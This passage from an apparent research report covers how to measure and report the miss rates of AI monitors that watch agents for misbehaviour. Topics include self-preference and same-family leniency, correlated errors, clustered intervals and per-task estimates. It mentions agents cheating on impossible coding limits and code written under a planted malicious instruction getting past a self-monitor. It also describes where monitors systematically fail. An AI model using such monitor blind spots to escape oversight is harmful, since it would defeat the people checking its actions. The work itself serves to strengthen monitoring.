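A monitor may also miss misbehaviour because it is the same model as the agent, or a similar one. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write code or take actions with software tools, then rate the results. Models rated their own work as safer and more correct when asked in the same conversation than when shown identical work in a new one. In one coding test, a model rating code in a new conversation had a 99% chance of scoring a working patch above a failing one. This fell to 89% when the model wrote and rated the patch in a single response. In another setting, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve code written in response to a planted malicious instruction.

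Just telling the model that it had written the code made little difference. Developers can therefore avoid much of the problem by having the monitor judge each action in a new conversation. But they may not notice it if they test a monitor only on other models' work. In the coding test, the monitor ranked patches correctly 99% of the time when another model had written them, even if the conversation presented them as the monitor's own.

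Judges can also mark related models more generously. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for the accuracy of the model being marked. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). This pattern could arise without favouritism, because a judge that would give the same wrong answer will naturally mark it as correct.

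Familiar wording may also be part of the reason judges favor models from their own family. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), every open-weight model family tested favored its own members, and controlling for how predictable each judge found the text removed about 61% of the effect. The pattern may not be universal, since *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to their own families but Llama and Mistral judges did not.

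These three studies of related models compared answer quality, so they don't show how much more misbehaviour a monitor would miss when watching a model from its own family. If the effect carries over to monitoring, two monitors from the agent's family could both be lenient towards the same acts. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), a second Qwen model that checked the first one's judgements raised accuracy from 66.5% to 74.0% on questions with misleading appeals to authority. A checker from another family did better on three of the four kinds of misleading cue, but which outside checker did best depended on the cue.

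### Hard cases or shared training?

Two monitors may miss the same misbehaviour because it would be hard for any monitor to detect, or because they learned from similar data and have the same gaps. A monitor from another company won't help much in the first case, but a sufficiently different one could help a lot in the second.

The family patterns in Apollo's data support the second explanation. So does *SynthAVE*, where errors correlated at 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. But Kohli found only slightly higher correlations within families, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. This does not rule out shared training, because companies train their models on much of the same public text.

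Attempts to adjust for difficulty have left most of the overlap unexplained. Kohli grouped questions by how much people disagreed about them. Differences in disagreement accounted for about 13% to 34% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve, depending on the dataset. Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty by the errors of weaker models, and adjusting for it left the correlation between leading models almost unchanged on their main dataset. But a question can be hard for leading models even if people agree on it and weaker models get it right, so neither adjustment rules out the first explanation.

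Comparisons with people suggest more strongly that difficult questions aren't the only reason models' errors overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between those of human forecasters. If difficulty were the whole explanation, people's errors should overlap more than they do. Part of the difference may be because individual people are less consistent, which would lower the correlation between their errors.

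Wrong labels could also produce much of the overlap. Suppose three judges each make independent errors on 3% of pairs, but 5% of the reference labels are wrong. The judges will appear to err on about 8% of pairs, and their apparent errors will have a correlation of 0.59, close to what Hossain and colleagues found for the three leading models. Randomly changing up to 10% of the labels barely affected the correlation in their main panel, but those judges were wrong on more than a third of pairs, so a few bad labels made little difference. Bad labels could account for a larger share of the apparent errors when judges are more accurate.

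To separate these explanations, researchers would need individual verdicts on the same misbehaviour from many monitors, including several from each family and a range of capabilities. They would also need several trajectories per task and carefully human-checked labels. The benchmark by Yang and colleagues comes close, since its 12 proprietary and 10 open-source monitors all judged the same misbehaving responses. If only one family's monitors missed a response, shared training would be the likelier cause. Experts could then examine the responses that every family missed, as in the crossed experiment described earlier, to determine whether those responses are hard to judge or current models share a gap.

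Researchers could get more direct evidence by training one base model on two different sets of misbehaviour, and two different base models on the same set, then checking whether the misses depended on the base model or the examples. In a similar small-scale experiment, Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same Qwen model, changing only the random seed. The two judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. A common origin therefore seems to add to the overlap, but different models still had many errors in common.

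## Can error rates be measured case by case?

To know which tasks are hard for a monitor, or whether two monitors share their hard tasks, a developer needs a miss rate for each task. These rates are much harder to measure than an average because chance can make equally hard tasks look different, as the earlier example of 50 tasks showed. Suppose a monitor misses 5% of misbehaviour in every one of 100 tasks, and a developer tests it on 20 misbehaving trajectories from each. About seven or eight tasks will show a miss rate of 15% or more by chance, and a list of hard tasks based on this test would include them even though they are no harder than the rest.

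Seeing no misses on one task also proves little. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after 30 trials without a miss, the 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate is still nearly 10%. Drug safety specialists use this "rule of three" for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups of patients. Showing that a miss rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a miss. Doing this for 100 tasks would take about 300,000 labelled examples of misbehaviour.

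Very hard tasks are easier to find. The hypothetical monitor B misses 38.1% of misbehaviour in each of its hard tasks, so 20 trajectories from one of them would include four or more misses about 98% of the time. That would almost never happen in its ordinary tasks, where it misses 0.1%. Moderate differences need far more data, with roughly 200 trajectories from a task needed to tell a 10% miss rate from a 5% one. Suspicion scores can reduce the number of trajectories needed because they show how close each one came to the threshold. The 1998 speaker study tested scores instead of errors for a similar reason.

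Repeated runs can only partly answer some questions about the whole set of tasks. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, considers a language model that attempts each problem *n* times. A moderate *n* is enough to estimate the share of problems that the model solves at least half the time. But the attempts give only a useful lower bound on the share it can ever solve, because the model may still have a small chance of solving a problem it failed every time. Similarly, a developer can estimate how many tasks have a miss rate above 50%, but can't show that the monitor never misses anything in the rest.

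### How much the tasks differ

A developer who can't measure each task's miss rate precisely can still estimate how much the rates vary. Suppose the tasks' miss rates have a mean of *p̄* and a variance of σ², and the developer runs *n* independent trials on each task. The number of misses varies for two reasons. Within a task with miss rate *p*, luck gives it a variance of *np*(1 − *p*), which averages *n*[*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) − σ²] over all tasks. The expected number, *np*, also differs between tasks, which adds *n*²σ². The total is

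*n p̄*(1 − *p̄*) + *n*(*n* − 1)σ².

If ρ = σ² / [*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)], this becomes

*n p̄*(1 − *p̄*)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

This is the variance of the beta-binomial distribution, in which the miss rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The same derivation works for any other distribution of miss rates. The number ρ is the intra-case correlation, where each case is a task. It is 0 if every task has the same miss rate, and 1 if the monitor always misses misbehaviour in some tasks and never misses it in the others.

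The factor in square brackets, the design effect, shows how much the variance grows because trials on the same task tend to have the same outcome. Monitor B has a ρ of 0.35, so with 20 trials per task the factor is 1 + (19 × 0.35) = 7.65. A test with 20 trials in each of 50 tasks therefore measures B's average miss rate about as precisely as 131 independent trials would (1,000 / 7.65). The standard error is 1.2 percentage points, but a developer who treated all 1,000 trials as independent would calculate 0.44.

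Biometric testers face the same problem. An annex to BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 19795-1* (2006), the British edition of the international testing standard, covers the rule of three and a "rule of 30". Under the rule of 30, 30 errors are enough for 90% confidence that the true rate is within about 30% of the measured one. But the annex presents both rules for comparisons that are independent and identically distributed. If a monitor's 30 misses all come from two tasks, the estimate of its average miss rate is much less precise.

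Estimates of ρ for AI systems are often high, though most are for agents doing tasks rather than monitors. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran agents up to 64 times on each question in two benchmarks. They found values from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, which tests reasoning and tool use, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests finding and combining information. They treat a high value as a sign of reliability, since the agent does the same thing each time. For a monitor's misses, a high value means that if the monitor misses misbehaviour in a task once, it will probably miss it there again.

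Systems that look for flaws in software are closer to monitors. *HoF-Bench* (2026) had AI systems search repeatedly for known security flaws. Repeated passes over the same flaw had more similar outcomes than a binomial model predicts, and a beta-binomial model predicted the results much better. *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1* (2021) found strong evidence that error rates also differ among human firearms examiners. It used a beta-binomial model because it had too little data on any one examiner.

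### Wider intervals and more tasks

A developer can calculate a realistic margin of error without choosing a distribution for the miss rates. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which economists and other social scientists use when observations come in groups. With *N* results *s*, whose mean is *s̄*, the formula is

SE² = SE₀² + (1/*N*²) Σ (*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*sⱼ* − *s̄*),

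where SE₀ is the ordinary standard error and the sum covers every ordered pair of different results from the same cluster. If a monitor tends to miss several acts in the same task, their products are positive and the standard error grows. If results within each task are unrelated, the sum is close to zero. If they are identical, each task counts as a single observation.

Miller found that, on Anthropic's models, the correction made the standard error 3.05 times as large for DROP, a test with many questions about each passage of text. The factor was 1.88 for MGSM, which asks the same math problems in several languages, and only 1.10 for a second reading test.

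The right margin of error also depends on whether the developer wants the error rate for the tasks in the test or for new ones. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 language models on 99 programming problems, running each problem five times with each of two prompts. The median ρ was 0.74. Treating all the runs as independent gave intervals about half as wide as they should be for new problems, but twice as wide as they should be for the same 99. Differences in difficulty add uncertainty only if the next test uses different problems. A monitor that always fails on two of 50 tasks and never on the others will have a 4% error rate on those 50 every time, but could have a rate of 0% or 10% on 50 new ones.

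For a fixed number of trials, more tasks give a better estimate of the average than more trials on each task. With *m* tasks and *T* trials on each, the variance of the measured average is

σ²/*m* + [*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) − σ²]/(*mT*).

The second part depends only on the total number of trials, *mT*, and the first shrinks only with more tasks. For monitor B, the same 1,000 trials could give any of these results:

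| Tasks | Trials per task | Equivalent independent trials | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 131 | 1.2 points |
| 200 | 5 | 417 | 0.7 points |
| 500 | 2 | 741 | 0.5 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.4 points |

The last design gives the best estimate of the average, but it can't distinguish B from monitor A, which misses 2% in every task, because estimating ρ takes at least two trials per task. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three trials per task were enough for a rough estimate, typically within about 0.1 of the value from other problems in their set. They also give a formula for the best number of trials per task when new tasks are expensive. If a new task cost ten times as much as another trajectory from an existing task, the formula would give about four trials per task for B.

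No formula helps if the test contains no hard tasks. If 5% of tasks are hard for B, a random sample of 50 tasks has about an 8% chance of including none of them. The developer would then measure a miss rate of around 0.1%, with a small clustered standard error. The rule of three also applies to tasks, so the developer needs about 60 randomly chosen tasks to be 95% sure of including at least one that is hard for B. If only 1% of tasks were hard, the developer would need about 300.

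### Pulling noisy estimates towards the average

If a monitor misses three of 20 acts in one task but only 5% overall, the best estimate for that task is probably somewhere between 15% and 5%. A hierarchical model estimates the spread of miss rates from all the tasks together, then uses it to adjust each task's rate. In the beta-binomial model, the adjusted estimate is

*w* × (the task's own rate) + (1 − *w*) × (the average rate), where *w* = *n*ρ / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

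With 20 trials and a ρ of 0.05, *w* is 0.51 and the estimate for this task is about 10%. If ρ were zero, *w* would also be zero, and every task's estimate would be the average. For monitor B, with a ρ of 0.35, *w* is 0.92, and a hard task with eight misses in 20 would have an estimate of about 37%, close to its raw 40%. The model therefore moves estimates closer to the average when chance could explain more of the differences between tasks.

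This matters most for questions about repeated misbehaviour, where raw rates can be badly wrong. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of misbehaviour in some task. The chance that it misses all of five independent acts is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. A developer who measured the miss rate with five trials and raised the result to the fifth power would get 0.16% on average, about 160 times too high. Most of that average comes from the occasional test with two or three misses.

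Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) tested a hierarchical model on a similar problem in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*. From five attempts per question, they estimated how often AI models would solve a question 60 times in a row, and how often they would solve it at least once in up to 60 attempts. Estimates from raw success rates were off by about 13 to 15 percentage points on average. The hierarchical model reduced this error to about 5 to 7 points on sets of 30 to 53 mathematics problems, and to 1.4 points on 3,600 science questions. But with 30 problems and five attempts at each, the 95% intervals were still 25 to 30 points wide. When there were enough attempts to estimate the quantity directly, those estimates were more accurate than the hierarchical model's.

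Hierarchical models can also guide further testing. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a method that stops testing a task once the model's behaviour on it looks consistent, and uses the remaining trials on more variable tasks. This saves money when the aim is to estimate an average. It is riskier when the aim is to find hard tasks, because a task with no misses in ten trials looks consistent but could have a miss rate as high as 26%.

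### The worst case and other summaries

The highest measured miss rate is usually higher than that task's true rate. In the example with 100 equally hard tasks, the worst task will show a miss rate of about 20% on average, although the true rate is 5% everywhere. The developer picks that task because the monitor did badly on it, which was partly bad luck. The developer can correct for this by testing the worst-looking tasks again. Running 100 new trajectories on each of the eight worst tasks takes 800 in total, compared with 10,000 for all 100 tasks.

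Measures of spread have the same bias. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) examined six measures of how much a model's accuracy differs between groups of people, including the gap between the best and worst group. All six exaggerated the differences in simulations, and the error grew when the same people were divided into more groups. A developer who compared 15 age groups with 40 language groups might therefore conclude that language matters more than age, even if the true differences were the same.

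For the variance, Lum and colleagues recommend a simple correction:

true variance between groups ≈ measured variance − average sampling variance.

In the example with 100 tasks, the measured rates would have a standard deviation of about 4.9 percentage points, all of it due to the sampling variance of 0.05 × 0.95 / 20. Margins of error need a further correction because the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, adds noise of its own. When Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with identical accuracy, the usual 95% bootstrap intervals never included the true variance of zero, even after they subtracted the sampling variance. Subtracting both kinds of noise fixed this.

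No single summary describes everything a developer might want to know. The table gives the true values of five measures for the hypothetical monitors A and B and two others. Monitor E misses 0.1% of misbehaviour in half of its tasks and 3.9% in the other half.

| Measure | A | B | B with every miss rate halved | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average miss rate | 2% | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| Share of misses in the worst tenth of tasks | 10% | 96% | 96% | 20% |
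| Tail average (miss rate in the worst tenth) | 2% | 19.1% | 9.6% | 3.9% |
| Worst-group rate, if the hard tasks form a group | 2% | 38.1% | 19.1% | 3.9% |
| ρ | 0 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.02 |

The share of misses in the worst tenth is easy to understand, but it doesn't change when a developer halves every miss rate. Noise can also inflate it. If monitor A were tested on 200 tasks with 20 trajectories each, about 42% of its misses would appear to fall in the worst tenth of tasks. To avoid this, the developer can use half of each task's trajectories to find the worst tenth and the other half to count the misses, which would give monitor A a score of about 10%.

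The tail average shows how high the error rate is on the hardest tasks, and it varies less than the single worst rate because it combines many tasks. The worst-group rate is the most useful for deciding where to restrict an agent, but it depends on how the tasks are grouped. A developer needs ρ to plan a test, but ρ can make large relative differences look small. For example, Monitor E is 39 times as likely to miss misbehaviour in one half of its tasks as in the other, yet its ρ is only 0.02.

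### Guarantees for individual cases and for groups

Barber and colleagues illustrate the gap between average and individual guarantees with a doctor whose predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25. Guaranteeing the result for each patient takes further assumptions. If patients' characteristics vary continuously, the doctor will almost never have seen an exact match for the next patient, and the data can't rule out a sudden change in outcomes for someone with exactly those characteristics. Without further assumptions, the only prediction intervals certain to be valid for that patient are infinitely wide on average. Similarly, an AI monitor that had to guarantee its miss rate on every new task would have to flag nearly everything.

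Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker guarantee, which covers every group that makes up at least a given share of the population. A developer could meet it by making the average guarantee much stricter. For example, to keep the miss rate at or below 2% in every group that accounts for at least 5% of misbehaviour, a developer could guarantee an average miss rate of at most 0.1% (5% × 2%). Even if every miss fell in one such group, that group's miss rate would be at most 2%. With the calibration method described earlier, this would require at least 999 labelled examples and no misses among them. Barber and colleagues prove that, for prediction intervals, no method that covers every such group can do substantially better than this crude approach.

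Guarantees are more practical for groups that the developer names in advance, such as coding, web browsing and email. The developer calibrates a separate threshold on labelled misbehaviour from each group, which gives each group its own average guarantee. If a trajectory's group can't be identified, the developer can apply the lowest threshold to all trajectories, which keeps every guarantee but adds wrongful flags. A guarantee for coding is still an average over coding tasks, so the monitor could miss a larger share of misbehaviour in one unusual repository. Narrower groups reduce this problem but require more labelled misbehaviour.

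### Labels and missing cases

Labelling errors can look like monitor errors, and they matter most when misses are rare. If 1% of the trajectories labelled as misbehaviour are in fact acceptable, and the monitor correctly passes them, a true miss rate of 2% will look like 3%. To show that a miss rate is below 0.1%, the developer would need labels with fewer than one such error in 1,000.

A developer may use a language model to label the trajectories. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns against running statistics directly on such labels. It recommends corrections that use a smaller set of human labels to estimate the error in the AI judge's average. This works for averages, but a correction for each task would need human labels from each task. Because misses are rare, people can often review every apparent miss. This review removes mistakes like those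 above, but it won't reveal misbehaviour that the model labelled acceptable.

Even tests designed to have clear answers can produce doubtful labels. OpenAI released datasets and code from its monitorability evaluations for other developers to use. One evaluation gives an agent coding tasks with limits that should be impossible to meet, such as a very short maximum length, and counts any passing solution as cheating. In a 2026 replication, DeepSeek-V4-Flash met a 96-character limit without cheating, with a working solution of 93 characters. In other runs, the agent treated an absurd limit as a typo and changed it. When the researchers counted only unjustified workarounds as cheating, the monitor's score on the length tests rose by about 17 percentage points.

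The replication also shows how cases can drop out of a test. OpenAI's tests with added hints keep only questions on which the hint clearly changes the model's answers. The researchers resampled the runs 100 times and applied this filter each time. With 90 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, they got these results for three versions of one model:

| Model size (parameters) | Problems that always passed the filter | Sometimes | Never |
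|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 9 | 27 | 54 |
| 14 billion | 7 | 21 | 62 |
| 32 billion | 15 | 15 | 60 |

Each version therefore had its own set of test problems, and a difference between their scores could come from the problems as much as from the models. Comparing the versions only on the problems common to all three sets would be fairer but leave very little data. A monitor that gets nine out of nine problems right could still fail on more than a quarter of similar problems.

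Measuring errors on real traffic avoids artificial tasks, but misses are hard to find there, as OpenAI acknowledged in March 2026. Suppose one trajectory in 1,000 contains misbehaviour and the monitor misses 2% of those. A reviewer reading random trajectories that the monitor passed would find about one miss in every 50,000. Wrongful flags are much easier to measure, even user by user, because reviewers only have to check the trajectories that the monitor flagged.

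OpenAI also reported that its monitor had caught everything that employees had reported independently. If there had been 30 such reports, the rule of three would put the miss rate below about 10%, but only for the kind of misbehaviour that employees notice. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a later test that replayed a small set of situations in which a model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This test had a similar limitation, because it could only include situations in which someone had noticed the original misbehaviour.

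### A minimal report

A developer could report a monitor's results by task in a short table. All the numbers here are invented.

| What to report | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Cases | 200 tasks, chosen at random from three months of coding work |
| Source of misbehaviour | Three models, instructed to misbehave |
| Exclusions | 15 further tasks, in which no model would misbehave |
| Trials | 20 misbehaving trajectories per task, 4,000 in total |
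| Labels | People checked every apparent miss and replaced nine mislabelled trajectories |
| Average miss rate | 2.0% (80 misses) |
| 95% interval for these tasks | 1.6% to 2.4% |
| 95% interval for new tasks, clustered by task | 0.9% to 3.1% |
| Wrongful flag rate at the same threshold | 1.0% of 10,000 acceptable trajectories |
| ρ between tasks | 0.26 |
| Share of misses in the worst tenth of tasks, on trajectories not used to choose them | 80% |
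| Tail average, on the same trajectories | 16% |
| Worst named group | Server configuration, 12% (95% interval 3% to 21%) |
| Worst single task | 11 misses in 20 at first, then 38 in 100 new trajectories |
| Tasks with no misses | 176, each with an upper bound of about 14% |

The developer should also publish the number of trials and misses for each task. Other researchers could then recalculate most of these figures, try different groupings, and check whether another monitor misses misbehaviour in the same tasks.
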